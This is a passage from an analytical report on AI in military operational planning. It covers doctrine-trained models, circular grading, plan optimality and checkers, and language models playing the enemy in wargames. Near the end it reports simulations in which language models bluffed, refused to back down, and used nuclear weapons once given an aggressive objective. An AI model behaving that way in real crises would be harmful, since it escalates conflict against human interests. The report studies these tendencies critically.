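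Training on doctrine clearly helped a small model, but GPT-5, a stronger general model, still did better. GPT-5's lead may be somewhat inflated because the researchers also used it to decide which questions to keep. The same automated process wrote the training and test questions, but it drew the test questions from passages held back from training. Five practitioners from a defence company checked a sample of 400 questions and found them acceptable. The results are decent evidence that the small model learned doctrine, but none of the questions required it to produce a plan, and the researchers do not intend it for real operations.

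The company EdgeRunner AI had made a bolder claim in October 2025. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reported that a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 1.6 million records matched GPT-5 on military tasks. At the medium reasoning setting, it made about 5 per cent fewer errors than GPT-5 on a general test of 5,000 questions. It made 39 per cent more on 142 questions about cyber operations, but the company counts this as a tie because the test is too small to rule out chance. The tests are secret, and another language model graded the answers, which had to match official doctrine. As with SALUTE, the tests did not include planning a battle.

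Only *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) reports grades for whole plans. It says 47 senior strategists gave the campaign plans of its 70-billion-parameter model an average of 8.42 out of 10, against 7.89 for plans by human experts. The paper gives little reason to rely on these results. It puts the training data at 2 billion tokens in one place but says in another that the model processed 2.048 trillion, which would mean about a thousand passes through the same text. It was published in January 2026 but lists a version from the last quarter of that year. The researchers withhold the model and the classified part of its training data. Forty-seven senior strategists of the same ranks also annotated the training plans, so the graders apparently judged a model trained on their own work.

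Language models do worse on tests of decisions than on tests of knowledge, and a model that knows what the manual recommends can still decide badly when reports are missing. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 136 historical scenarios. Performance collapsed when the researchers degraded 40 per cent of the information, and reasoning became unstable in models compressed to run on small devices. EdgeRunner 20B uses a similar degree of compression.

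### When doctrine grades its own plans

All these evaluations are circular. If doctrine is used both to generate a plan and to grade it, a high grade shows that the plan conforms to doctrine, not that it would succeed against an enemy.

Suppose a planner follows 100 rules, ten of which no longer suit the way the enemy fights. Graders who learned the same 100 rules give it full marks. If the developers correct those ten rules, the plans improve but the score drops to 90. Agreement between the planner and the graders cannot expose mistakes they share, and adding graders with the same training would not help.

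Real cases are less clear-cut, because officers also judge from experience and often disagree with the manual. CADET's evaluation may still be circular, because experts supplied its rules and the developers tuned its loss formula to match officers' expectations before other officers graded its plans. The checklists in MA-Bench may have the same problem, since experts also write them. Imanov and colleagues introduced the circularity in training. They penalised their model for straying from a numerical summary of doctrinal principles, then presented its 91 per cent precision on doctrinal consistency as a main result. They report that removing the component that enforces doctrine cut that precision by 13 percentage points but lowered the strategists' grade by only 0.4 out of 10.

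Conformity still matters where people rely on one another. A battalion ordered to "secure" a bridge has to understand the word as the brigade does. Ground and colleagues point out that officers in a coalition may disagree on whether an attack begins when the unit sets off or when it makes contact. Conformity is also the right test for legal limits, since a plan that breaks the law of armed conflict is unacceptable even if it would win. It is useful for routine work such as refuelling, where past experience is a good guide and a surprising method gains nothing. It is much less useful in choosing where and when to attack, because the enemy probably knows the doctrine too and could predict a plan that follows it.

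## Feasible, acceptable and optimal plans

A plan can follow doctrine at every step and still get forces into position too late, lead to too many deaths or be much worse than an available alternative. An automated planner guarantees a property, such as timely arrival, if every plan it produces must have that property, provided its model of the battle is right. A hundred successful plans in a row are useful evidence that a planner is reliable, but not a guarantee.

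### What US doctrine requires

The U.S. Army guide treats a course of action as valid if it passes five tests. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* defines each in one line. The examples below come from the invented river crossing.

| Test | Definition | A course that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Accomplishes the mission with the available time, space and resources | The tanks must cross before the engineers can finish the bridge |
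| Acceptable | Worth the cost | Taking the ridge costs more soldiers than the ridge is worth |
| Suitable | Accomplishes the task and purpose | The brigade crosses but leaves the enemy on the ridge |
| Distinguishable | Differs from the other courses | Only the order of two battalions changes |
| Complete | Addresses all the tasks | Nobody guards the bridge |

Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, still lists the same five criteria. None of them requires a course to be the best available, or close to it. Brender, a retired major who taught the planning process, counts a course as suitable once the friendly force is more likely to win than not, so a course with a 55 per cent chance of success and one with a 90 per cent chance both pass.

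The staff then compares the remaining courses to find the better one. Under the Army guide, it scores each course on measurable criteria and sets a benchmark for each criterion. In the guide's example, fewer than 136 casualties counts as an advantage. The benchmark shows whether a course is good in itself, which comparing the candidates with each other cannot do. The guide therefore discourages using the candidates' average as the benchmark, since three poor courses have a poor average.

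The guide also describes the full planning process as one that "seeks the optimal solution". In practice this means the best of about three courses, under weights that somebody chose. Brender recommends the course with the lowest total risk, if the data behind it are good, and always gives risks to the mission more weight than risks to the force. The planner chooses how much more, and that choice can change which course is recommended. Suppose course A scores 4 for risk to the mission and 6 for risk to the force, and course B scores 5 and 3. B has the lower total risk (13 against 14) if mission risk counts double, but A does (22 against 23) if it counts four times as much.

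### Six properties and what would prove them

Mathematicians use "optimal" more strictly. An optimal plan is at least as good as every alternative, under a stated measure and a stated assumption about the enemy. The alternatives include every plan the model allows, even those nobody has thought of.

| Property | What would prove it | What can provide the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Internally consistent | A check that no two parts of the plan contradict each other | Any planner or checker that tests every constraint |
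| Feasible | A run through the plan showing that every task has the time, units and supplies it needs | A rule-based planner such as CADET, or a separate plan checker |
| Acceptable in risk | An estimate of losses and of the chance of failure that falls within the commander's limit | Software for the estimate, a commander for the limit |
| Optimal against one assumed enemy plan | A proof that no other friendly plan does better against it | A solver or a search that covers every alternative |
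| Optimal in the worst case (minimax) | A proof that no other friendly plan has a better worst result | A complete game search |
| Within a known distance of optimal | A proven limit on how good any plan could be | A solver or search that calculates such limits |

A language model can write a feasible, acceptable or optimal plan, but the way it works guarantees none of these properties. Kott and colleagues say that CADET provides a strong measure of a plan's technical feasibility, but it doesn't guarantee feasibility, because it also completes plans that break its own limits. If CADET highlights no problems in a plan, an officer can conclude only that the plan fits the program's model.

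Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that a plan can be fluent and coherent but still omit a critical decision or overlook conflicting evidence. For example, failing to assign anyone to guard the bridge creates no contradiction between cells of the matrix and leaves no unit short of fuel.

Proving that a plan is optimal takes much more computation than showing that it is consistent or feasible. A program can check consistency and feasibility by examining only that plan, but to prove optimality it has to show that no other feasible plan is better.

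### The worst case and a known distance

Suppose the brigade must decide where its 2nd Battalion should wait for the enemy reserve. The table gives invented figures for how many hours late the brigade would take the ridge.

| Position of the 2nd Battalion | Enemy takes the north road | Enemy takes the south road | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| North road | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| South road | 10 | 2 | 10 |
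| Near the bridge | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If the staff assumes the enemy will take the north road, the best position is on that road. The minimax choice is the position near the bridge, which has the least bad worst case. If the enemy does take the north road, the brigade needs three more hours with the minimax choice. Minimax planning assumes that the enemy always finds the most harmful reply, but a real enemy may be too tired or too badly informed to do so. A commander with very good intelligence about the north road could reasonably choose the position there to save the three hours.

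There may be a better position than the three in the table, but a solver can put a limit on how much better it could be. Suppose the solver has proved that no plan can keep the delay below one hour on the north road or two hours on the south road. The enemy can always take the south road, so every plan has a worst case of at least two hours. Waiting near the bridge has a worst case of five hours, so it is at most three hours worse than the best possible plan, even though nobody has found that plan.

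This property is called bounded suboptimality. It addresses the danger of a grossly suboptimal plan, one far worse than an available alternative. Most commanders could accept a plan that is provably within three hours of the best. An acceptability limit alone would still allow the north-road plan to be ten hours worse than necessary.

Some search methods build in such a limit. A\*, a standard method for finding the shortest path, relies on estimates of the remaining distance that are never too high. Multiplying those estimates by 1.2 usually makes the search finish much sooner, and the path it finds is at most 20 per cent longer than the shortest one.

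### Optimal parts and a poor whole

CADET contains one procedure with a proven guarantee, Dijkstra's algorithm, which always finds the best route through a network if no segment has a negative weight. The guarantee covers one unit on one journey, under the measure the user picked, but not the plan as a whole.

The best plan for a brigade can include a route that is not the best for the battalion using it. Suppose two battalions have to reach an assembly area before they attack together. The main road takes 2 hours and a track takes 2.5 hours. Each battalion takes 1.5 hours to pass any point on its route. A planner that routes each battalion separately sends both down the main road. The second has to wait for the first to clear the start, so it arrives after 3.5 hours. If one battalion took the track, both would be in place after 2.5 hours.

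Routing software that accounts for traffic would fix this case, but the same problem can arise wherever one decision changes the value of another. The fastest route for the artillery may use up fuel the tanks need. Dijkstra's algorithm also takes the unit, the destination and the task as given.

### What a full guarantee costs

Classical planning has the strongest proofs of any branch of the field. It describes the world as a list of facts that are either true or false, such as "the bridge is open", and gives each action conditions and effects. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. One hundred facts allow about 10³⁰ possible states, and a brigade's plan involves far more than 100 facts.

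Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that even deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. No known method avoids exponential running time on the hardest problems. Many real problems are much easier, and accepting a suboptimal plan can make them easier still. Rearranging stacks of blocks is a standard example. Finding the fewest moves is computationally hard, but it is easy to put every misplaced block on the table and then rebuild the stacks. This takes at most two moves per misplaced block, and each of those blocks has to move at least once, so the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

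Hierarchical planning, the kind CADET uses, is harder in its general form, although it looks simpler because rules specify how to break up each task. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in the 1990s that the general form is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists. The difficulty comes from rules that let a task reappear among its own sub-tasks without limit. If such rules are banned, a program can always determine whether a plan exists, but it may take exponential time.

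CADET avoids all this by making essentially one pass, so a conflict that it highlights does not prove that no feasible plan exists.

Kott and Ownby describe game problems, which involve an opponent, as "tremendously more complex" than problems without one. If each side has ten sensible options at every turn, three moves, the length of CADET's chain of action, reaction and counteraction, give 1,000 possible sequences. Ten moves give 10 billion, which a program that examines a million a second could cover in just under three hours. Twenty moves would take it about three million years.

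Game programs use alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that cannot change the result. At best, it reduces the ten-move search to about 200,000 sequences with no loss of certainty. Checking them takes a fifth of a second at a million sequences a second, a speed that suits a board game. If a program needs one second to work out the movement, losses and supplies for each sequence, the pruned search takes more than two days. The method also assumes that the two sides take turns and see each other's moves, whereas in battle they act at the same time and hide what they are doing.

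### The methods CADET's designers declined

Kott and colleagues chose among existing methods by four criteria. The method had to combine planning, scheduling and routing closely, cover many kinds of action with a modest amount of stored knowledge, include reasoning about the enemy, and stay within the commander's concept and within doctrine that users understood. No criterion concerned how close the plan came to the best one, so a guarantee did not count in a method's favor.

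| Method | What it offered | Why they declined it |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | Rigour, provable properties and in many cases optimal plans | Weak on scheduling and routing; the model of the world becomes too large to build |
| SIPE-2, a planner also developed for military use | Monitoring and repair of plans during execution, and tools for writing rules | Only a loose link to a separate scheduler; no built-in reasoning about the enemy |
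| Adversarial Planner | A search for enemy moves that would defeat an action, plus monitoring and repair | Costly descriptions of every action; scheduling not integral; counteractions that users might not follow |
| Game-theoretic methods | An explicit, rigorous treatment of the opponent | Hard to hold to the commander's strategy; suited to moving and firing but not to tasks such as coordination |

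These were reasonable choices for a laptop around 2000. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, CADET lacks the provable properties of classical planning.

Their objection that a game solver would replace the commander's strategy is weaker than it looks, however, because a program could keep the commander's plan fixed and search only for the enemy's most damaging reply. This would show how badly the plan could go and leave the commander in charge of the concept, though it would not make the plan optimal. It would also take much less computation than a full game search. With ten turns and ten options per turn, only the enemy's five turns remain open, which leaves 100,000 sequences instead of 10 billion. Kott and Ownby saw promise in newer game-solving techniques by 2005, and a later programme, RAID, built a planner around them.

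### What solvers and checkers can certify

Checking a plan is far easier than finding one. A plan checker, or validator, takes a formal description of the problem and a proposed plan, which can come from an officer, a rule-based planner or a language model. It goes through the actions in order, testing whether each action's conditions are true and updating the facts, then checks whether the plan has reached the goal. For a plan of CADET's size, up to 500 actions, this takes a computer almost no time.

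Optimising solvers can prove more about a plan, but on narrower problems. When scheduling trucks over bridges, a modern solver can report the best schedule it has found and a proven lower limit on the time any schedule would take. If the best schedule takes 10 hours and the limit is 9, that schedule is at most an hour longer than the optimum. The solver may close that gap and prove the schedule optimal, or the staff may stop it when the gap is small enough. Some research planning programs also output a proof that no better plan exists, which a separate, simpler program can check.

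Checkers are especially useful with language models. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed combining the two in an LLM-Modulo framework. The language model generates a plan and a set of checkers tests it. If the plan fails, the checkers return the errors and the language model generates another, until a plan passes or time runs out. If the checkers are correct, every plan that passes is guaranteed to be feasible in their model of the problem, however unreliable the language model is.

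The loop cannot guarantee that a plan will pass. If 60 per cent of a model's attempts were feasible and its failures were independent, five attempts would produce at least one feasible plan about 99 per cent of the time. But failures are rarely independent. A model that gets the workings of bridging equipment wrong may repeat the mistake in all five attempts. The first plan to pass may also be far from the best, since a feasibility checker does not search for better ones.

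The harder problem is writing the formal description, which means turning the order, the map and the intelligence reports into facts and rules that a checker can use. If a language model writes both the description and the plan, it can misread the order and produce a plan that fits the misreading, and the checker will approve it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues observe that most tests of AI agents have an outcome that outsiders can verify, such as a repaired piece of software, and that operational planning has none. In late 2026, a headquarters could use existing methods to certify that convoys do not collide, that guns are in range, that fuel lasts and that no planned strike falls inside a protected area, but no checker can certify that crossing the river is the right decision.

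### Every guarantee depends on a model

A proof about a plan guarantees a result in the real world only if the model's assumptions are true. CADET's input, for example, includes a rating of how easily vehicles can move along each stretch of ground. If heavy rain turns a track rated "high" into mud, that rating is wrong. Dijkstra's algorithm still correctly finds the fastest route in the model, but trucks that use the track get stuck.

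Losses are a more serious case, because the models that predict them are poor. When D'Souza and colleagues tested Dupuy's method, the basis of CADET's formula, it was typically wrong by a factor of more than three. A solver that used such a formula might prove that a plan's losses are within 5 per cent of the lowest possible, and the real losses could still be three times the forecast. If the formula were wrong by the same factor for every plan, the order of the plans would not change, so the proof would still have some value. But it would not if the formula underestimated losses in, say, town fighting, because the solver would then tend to choose plans that send soldiers into towns.

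A guarantee also covers only the enemy options in the model. In the example with the two roads, waiting near the bridge is the minimax choice among three positions against two enemy moves. If the enemy sends drones against the bridge instead, the worst case of five hours no longer applies. An optimiser can make such gaps more dangerous because it searches for the highest score, so it tends to select plans whose weaknesses the model leaves out.

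It is sensible to ask for the plan's assumptions and then vary them. A staff could have the software plan again with the bridge two hours late, the enemy a third stronger or the track closed. If the same course stays close to the best each time, its advantage probably doesn't depend on a single assumption, though this doesn't prove that it would hold in the real battle.

### Whether a good plan now beats a perfect one later

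Kott and colleagues defend CADET's lack of optimality by citing Patton's preference for a good plan now over a perfect one next week. The argument is strong in war, but its most important premise is that the quick plan is good, and checking only that a plan is feasible does not establish this.

Patton's rule also holds only if delay lowers the chance of success by more than the better plan would raise it. Suppose a quick plan has a 70 per cent chance of success and a better one 80 per cent, and each hour of delay lets the enemy dig in and lowers the chance by 3 percentage points. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the better plan takes less than about three hours and 20 minutes. If the quick plan's chance is actually only 40 per cent, waiting is worthwhile for up to about 13 hours. A commander who cannot tell these cases apart cannot know whether the rule applies. Waiting may also do very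 little harm, for example when the brigade has to wait a day for its bridging equipment anyway.

Patton was comparing a plan now with a plan next week, but with software the delay can be minutes. CADET's users typically needed 5 to 30 minutes to get a plan into satisfactory shape. Another ten minutes of searching would take up little of the four hours a brigade might have for this work. Officers who keep changing the outline need an answer in seconds, but the software can show them a quick plan and keep looking for a better one while they read it. Officers may have to trade quality for speed when the enemy has already arrived, but much less so the evening before.

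Planning quickly is easier to justify if the force can correct the plan later. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) describes planning as an adaptive process against "a wilful adversary", in which staffs keep revising the plan after they issue it. The U.S. Army has a separate rapid process for decisions during an operation, in which staffs look for a timely and effective solution instead of an optimal one. They start from an existing order, with a concept and priorities they have already worked through, and run a quick mental wargame to check that the change is feasible, suitable and acceptable. An automated planner that creates a new concept in seconds has no such earlier work to rely on.

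Some decisions cannot be corrected in time. Artillery can switch to a new target within minutes, but a brigade cannot quickly bring back two battalions from the far bank of a river after the enemy has destroyed the bridge.

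## When the predicted enemy reaction is wrong

A plan that rests on a wrong guess about the enemy can leave two battalions stranded. Kott and colleagues describe how CADET could make such a guess. A rule predicts an enemy reaction, but in this battle the friendly force has a very effective counteraction. An intelligent enemy would see that and do something else, in which case "a large portion of the plan becomes erroneous".

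The passage of lines shows how one wrong prediction affects the rest of a plan. CADET's rule predicts that the enemy will shell the 1st Brigade whenever enemy guns are in range. Suppose drones have already found those guns and three battalions of friendly artillery are ready to fire back. The enemy would lose its guns within minutes of firing, so its commander keeps them silent and sends anti-tank teams to the road beyond the passage point. The plan still reserves drones and artillery for an exchange of fire that doesn't happen, and CADET has scheduled later tasks around those reservations. It has also subtracted the predicted shelling losses from the brigade's strength, and it has planned no task for dealing with the anti-tank teams.

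Predicting the wrong enemy reaction also makes a plan look better than it is. The counteraction works well against the predicted reaction, so the plan shows low losses and little delay. A reviewer who sees the enemy sacrifice all its guns for no gain should question whether a real enemy would react that way.

### Two plans and one prediction

The scores in this example are invented. They run from 0 to 100, and a higher score is better for the friendly force.

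| | Enemy reacts as predicted | Enemy reacts differently | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Plan Q | 65 | 60 | 60 |

A planner that treats the prediction as a fact looks only at the first column and picks P. An enemy that discovers or guesses P will prefer the other reaction, which cuts the score from 80 to 30. The other reaction also helps the enemy against Q, but only by 5 points. Q has the better worst case, so it is the minimax choice.

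P can still be the right plan if the prediction is reliable enough. If p is the probability that the enemy reacts as predicted, P scores 80p + 30(1 − p) on average and Q scores 65p + 60(1 − p). P has the higher average when p is above two-thirds, because choosing P over Q gains 15 points if the prediction is right and loses 30 if it is wrong. P leads by 70 to 64 when p is 80 per cent, but Q leads by 62.5 to 55 when p is 50 per cent.

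The probability p is hard to estimate because the enemy chooses its reaction. Suppose the enemy shelled eight of the last ten crossings. That record is a poor guide to the next crossing if the friendly force has since become much better at finding guns. In the table, the unpredicted reaction is better for the enemy whichever plan it faces. A staff that puts p above two-thirds therefore needs a reason to think the enemy would not choose that reaction. For example, the enemy may lack the units for it, be unable to see what the brigade is doing, or have orders to shell every crossing.

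Comparing several courses of action does not solve the problem if the same rule predicts the enemy's reaction to all of them. The staff would still compare 80 with 65, which would reinforce the mistake.

### Several predictions at once

A brigade's plan usually depends on more than one prediction. If it depends on five, each 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵), even though four of the five come true on average. For the whole set to reach the two-thirds that P requires, each prediction would have to be about 92 per cent likely.

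Real predictions are seldom independent. If the staff has misread the enemy's intent, several predictions will fail together. In the extreme case, there is an 80 per cent chance that all five hold and a 20 per cent chance that none do. The whole plan is then more likely to work than if the predictions were independent, but if it fails, the brigade has no working part of it left to use.

Some predictions also matter much more than others. If the enemy's guns don't fire and no later task depends on the counter-fire, the division has wasted some drone flights. If the enemy reserve takes a different road than predicted, most of the plan for the river crossing fails. So it helps to know which tasks depend on which prediction. CADET's users could click on a cell of the matrix to see the units and places connected with it, and CADET's timing constraints already link tasks. A program with that information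 could list every task that would change if a given reaction did not happen.

### The defence from expert rules

Kott and colleagues admit that CADET can produce a suboptimal plan, but argue that a grossly suboptimal one is improbable. Their reason is that the rules for enemy reactions "do implicitly account for probable counteractions". Kott and Ownby repeat the argument in almost the same words. Neither paper spells out the steps, but the argument seems to need four premises:

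1. When experts chose a reaction for a rule, they considered how the friendly force would probably counter it, and they left out reactions that were easy to counter.
2. A reaction that makes sense in general also makes sense in the battle at hand.
3. The enemy chooses its reactions as the experts would.
4. A plan built around sensible reactions is not far worse than the alternatives.

The experts probably considered counteractions, since officers learn to plan by the action-reaction-counteraction (ARC) method, but the finished rule doesn't record that reasoning. The published rule for the passage of lines checks only whether enemy guns are in range, so a reader can't tell which friendly counteraction the expert had in mind or how strong it was. If the division later receives radars that locate guns after their first shot, shelling becomes a much worse idea for the enemy, but the rule stays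 the same. An unrecorded reason behind a CADET rule may be good when the expert gives it, but it becomes less likely to hold each year afterwards.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the general case to a particular battle. Kott and colleagues themselves say that the failure arises "under a specific set of circumstances". An expert who has allowed for the probable counteraction has allowed for the usual situation, but the failure occurs in unusual ones. They could answer that a rule can choose among several reactions according to the state of the battlefield, so an expert could add "unless drones have already found the guns". Someone would then have to foresee each such exception. The general exception "unless the friendly force can counter this easily" would cover them all, but to apply it the program has to work out the counteraction before it chooses the reaction.

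That would be a very shallow search. With 20 tasks, three possible reactions to each and three counteractions to each reaction, a program that checked each task separately would have 180 cases to examine, compared with 12 billion billion combinations for the whole plan. It would miss any effect of one task on another, but it would catch cases where guns fire and are then destroyed. The stated reasons for avoiding search are speed and the need for plans that officers can follow, and neither seems to rule this out.

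The experts may also be wrong about how the enemy chooses. They are American officers imagining someone else's decisions, and according to Ground and colleagues they mispredicted how younger officers in their own army would use drones. A good reply is that enemy officers are short of time too, and many would shell the passage of lines because they are drilled to, even when they lose their guns as a result. The prediction would then come true and the plan would do very well, but because of the enemy's mistake rather than the experts' allowance for counteractions.

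Sensible reactions do not make a good plan if the commander's outline is poor, though Kott and colleagues could fairly reply that the outline is the commander's responsibility. An enemy can also combine moves that are manageable one at a time. If it shells the crossing site while attacking the bridge, for example, the responses to both could need the same friendly artillery.

The argument in CADET's defence gives a decent reason to expect that an experienced officer would find most enemy reactions in a CADET plan natural, but a much weaker reason to think that gross errors are rare.

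### How often it happens

Nobody seems to have published a count of wrongly predicted enemy reactions. Neither Kott and colleagues nor Kott and Ownby give an error rate. In the main evaluation of CADET, which covered five scenarios, officers graded the finished matrices on paper and no one played the enemy.

Five plans would have been too few in any case. A planner that makes gross errors in 45 per cent of its plans would still produce five in a row without a gross error about 5 per cent of the time, so five such plans could not rule out an error rate that high with the usual 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, a tester would need 59 plans in a row without a gross error.

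The test would need an opponent who has read the plan and picks the most damaging reaction within the enemy's means. A simulation would then score the plan against that reaction and do the same for a few alternative plans. RAID, a later programme, compared its predictions with live opponents' moves, but it was a different planner. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for human staffs either. They use the same ARC method and often assume one enemy course, so CADET may be no worse.

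### Remedies

CADET's knowledge base can already hold several enemy reactions to one task, and its rules can select more than one. The plan then includes a counteraction for each. Preparing for both shelling and anti-tank teams takes more drones and guns than preparing for one of them, and a force that prepares for everything has little left for its own attack. If the rules select only one reaction, the plan still depends on a single prediction, though a better informed one.

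Planning for the most dangerous enemy course of action works in the two-plan example, where Q scores 60 against it and P scores 30, so the staff takes Q. But which course is most dangerous depends on the plan. In the river crossing, a staff that fears an enemy move on the south road and puts the 2nd Battalion there leaves the north road open, so its plan still relies on a prediction. Minimax avoids this by finding the worst enemy reaction to each plan separately. This requires scoring every plan against every reaction, and in the two-plan example minimax picks Q, which scores 15 points less than P when the enemy reacts as predicted.

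Sensitivity tests are faster. CADET needs about 20 seconds for a plan, so a staff could change each of 20 predicted reactions in turn and have the results in under seven minutes. The staff has to keep the original plan fixed, change only what the enemy does, and see how far the score falls. P's score would drop by 50 points and Q's by 5. An easy mistake is to let the software plan again from the start, because the new plan will account for the new reaction and look fine.

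A test like that needs a simulation that plays the plan out. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that generates operational plans, runs them through a demanding simulation and returns numerical results. It criticizes many other language-model systems for paying too little attention to physical execution and to how weapons engage their targets, and some for using a language model to judge plans without a detailed simulation. The criticism seems right, because a language model could easily describe a successful counter-attack by a battalion that has run out of fuel. A good simulation would catch the missing fuel, but it would still test the plan only against the enemy moves that a person or program had put into it.

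Prepared branches limit the damage from a wrong prediction. A branch is an alternative continuation of the plan, for use if a particular event occurs. Suppose a version of P holds one company back to deal with the unpredicted reaction. This lowers the score by 3 points, to 77, if the prediction is right, but raises it from 30 to 55 if the prediction is wrong. The new version beats Q whenever the prediction is more than about 30 per cent likely to be right, whereas the threshold for the original P is 67 per cent. If a staff can't estimate p reliably, a branch may be more useful than a better forecast. It works only if somebody notices in time what the enemy is doing and the reserve can still get there.

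All these remedies start from a list of reactions, and none of them adds a reaction that nobody has thought of. A red team, a group of people who attack the plan as the enemy would, can add one, ideally after reading the whole plan. Red teams are slow and expensive, and Wolfe (2026) adds in *Playing the Adversary* that they depend on which analysts are available and on those analysts' biases. A red team of officers from the same schools as the planners may also miss the same things. A staff with only an hour would probably do best to find the two or three predictions that most of the plan depends on and have the red team attack those.

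### Language models as the enemy

A language model can play the enemy at any hour and for very little money. Discussing such work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Mather told SIGNAL Media that it is "much harder" to establish whether the model behaves like the real adversary than whether it behaves like the human players who normally stand in for the adversary. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) built a wargame that could help with the comparison to human players. It has two friendly players and one enemy, and any of them can be a person or a language model.

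*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an early comparison of language models with experts, found considerable agreement at a high level but significant differences in individual actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. When a model simulated a discussion within a team, the imaginary players kept up a "farcical harmony". This could make a simulated enemy staff less realistic, because real staffs argue and sometimes choose badly as a result.

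In the most relevant recent game, described by Wolfe, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives. The game took place in November 2025, when the model was already old. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The institute's prompt weighted Russian priorities and institutions and penalised escalation. The attachés and four Russia specialists who had not taken part then assessed the model's play.

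They found it coherent and often effective. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. These measures, which would have pleased a human red team, split the allied players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the argument in public.

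The reviewers also found the model's Russia too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion, whereas the specialists expected more volatility and brinkmanship from Moscow. It had no supply problems, corruption or garbled reports. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty in the prompt and partly to the text used to train such models.

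For testing plans, participants' more serious complaint was that the model kept up its pressure whatever NATO did, in a way that sometimes seemed decided in advance. The prompt let NATO's actions change the weights, but only by steps such as 0.1, which made no meaningful difference to the pattern of behaviour. Like a stored rule, such an opponent reacts too little to the plan it faces, so it would tend to miss the weakness that an intelligent enemy would exploit. Better prompts might fix this, and a 2026 model might do better with the same prompt. Wolfe concedes that it remains inherently difficult to show that a simulated adversary behaves accurately.

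*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' choices with those of human players in four crisis simulations. The players were business students, not experts, and the models received the same briefings and menus of actions as they did. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, that fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. The menus had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, which means that by the second round the models predicted the students' choices about as well as chance.

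Part of that gap may come from the students. Only one group played each country or organisation, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. The models' explanations are more informative. They focused on stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little reasoning about how to beat an opponent.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crisis games that three language models played against one another. On every turn, each model had to forecast its opponent's next action before choosing its own. The models bluffed, reasoned about what the other side believed, and never chose to accommodate or withdraw. Win rates changed sharply with deadlines. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. No people played, so the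 games cannot show whether experts would have done the same. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only after they have been calibrated against human reasoning.

A small change in the set-up can apparently turn a restrained simulated enemy into one that escalates. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell what caused the difference from Payne's results. But a staff officer who adds one sentence about the enemy's aims to a prompt may be deciding how the simulated enemy reacts without realising it.

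Running the model many times may not reveal the range of possible reactions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier experiments, that models resemble humans on average but become more deterministic as they become more capable. Twenty runs of a strong model might all produce the same reaction, which a staff could mistake for certainty. Other tools vary for no clear reason. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) got different suggestions from Microsoft Copilot on different days and considered that a major concern. They also saw some value in unlikely scenarios, since real adversaries do not always behave logically.

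None of these recent studies compared the moves of a language model and a team of human experts, each playing the enemy side in the same game. All of them concern national crises, where the choices are sanctions, threats and mobilisation. Predicting what an artillery commander will do in the next 30 minutes is a different problem, and perhaps an easier one, because terrain and the range of the guns narrow the choices.

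Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning without a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that use, which outsiders can audit. Matlin lists a "failure of strategic imagination" among the dangers. This is a strong reason not to accept a plan because it survived a simulated enemy, but a weaker reason not to ask a model for ideas. If a model suggests that the enemy might keep its guns silent and send anti-tank teams to the road, officers can check on the map whether the teams could get there and work out what they would do to the brigade. The idea is useful even if the model imitates the enemy poorly. But if the plan survives twenty simulated attacks, the staff has learned little unless the attacks differed from one another and at least some were good.

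Software that searches for damaging moves deals more directly with the risk that the predicted enemy reaction is wrong. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that the US Marine Corps planned to match military and civilian defence personnel against an AI opponent from the company Strategy Robot. According to the Marine Corps, the opponent uses computational game theory to generate courses of action, anticipate the human player's moves and adapt during the game, rather than following a fixed script. A language model is used only in the review afterwards, where players can discuss their decisions with it. The tournament was due to run from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027, and the announcement includes no earlier results against human players.

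## Blind grading against plans made by officers

The best-known evidence for the quality of CADET's plans comes from blind grading, in which judges score plans without knowing whether people or software made them. Kott and colleagues ran the test partly to answer the sceptics among the officers they had interviewed. They compare it to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, although their judges graded the plans without having to guess who had made them.

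### How the test worked

Kott and colleagues took five scenarios from US Army exercises, all brigade attacks that differed in terrain, forces, enemy and scheme of manoeuvre. For each, they found the original sketch and the synchronization matrix that a staff had written by hand. They then gave CADET the same outlines. A retired Army officer reviewed the resulting matrices and changed or deleted no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the entries.

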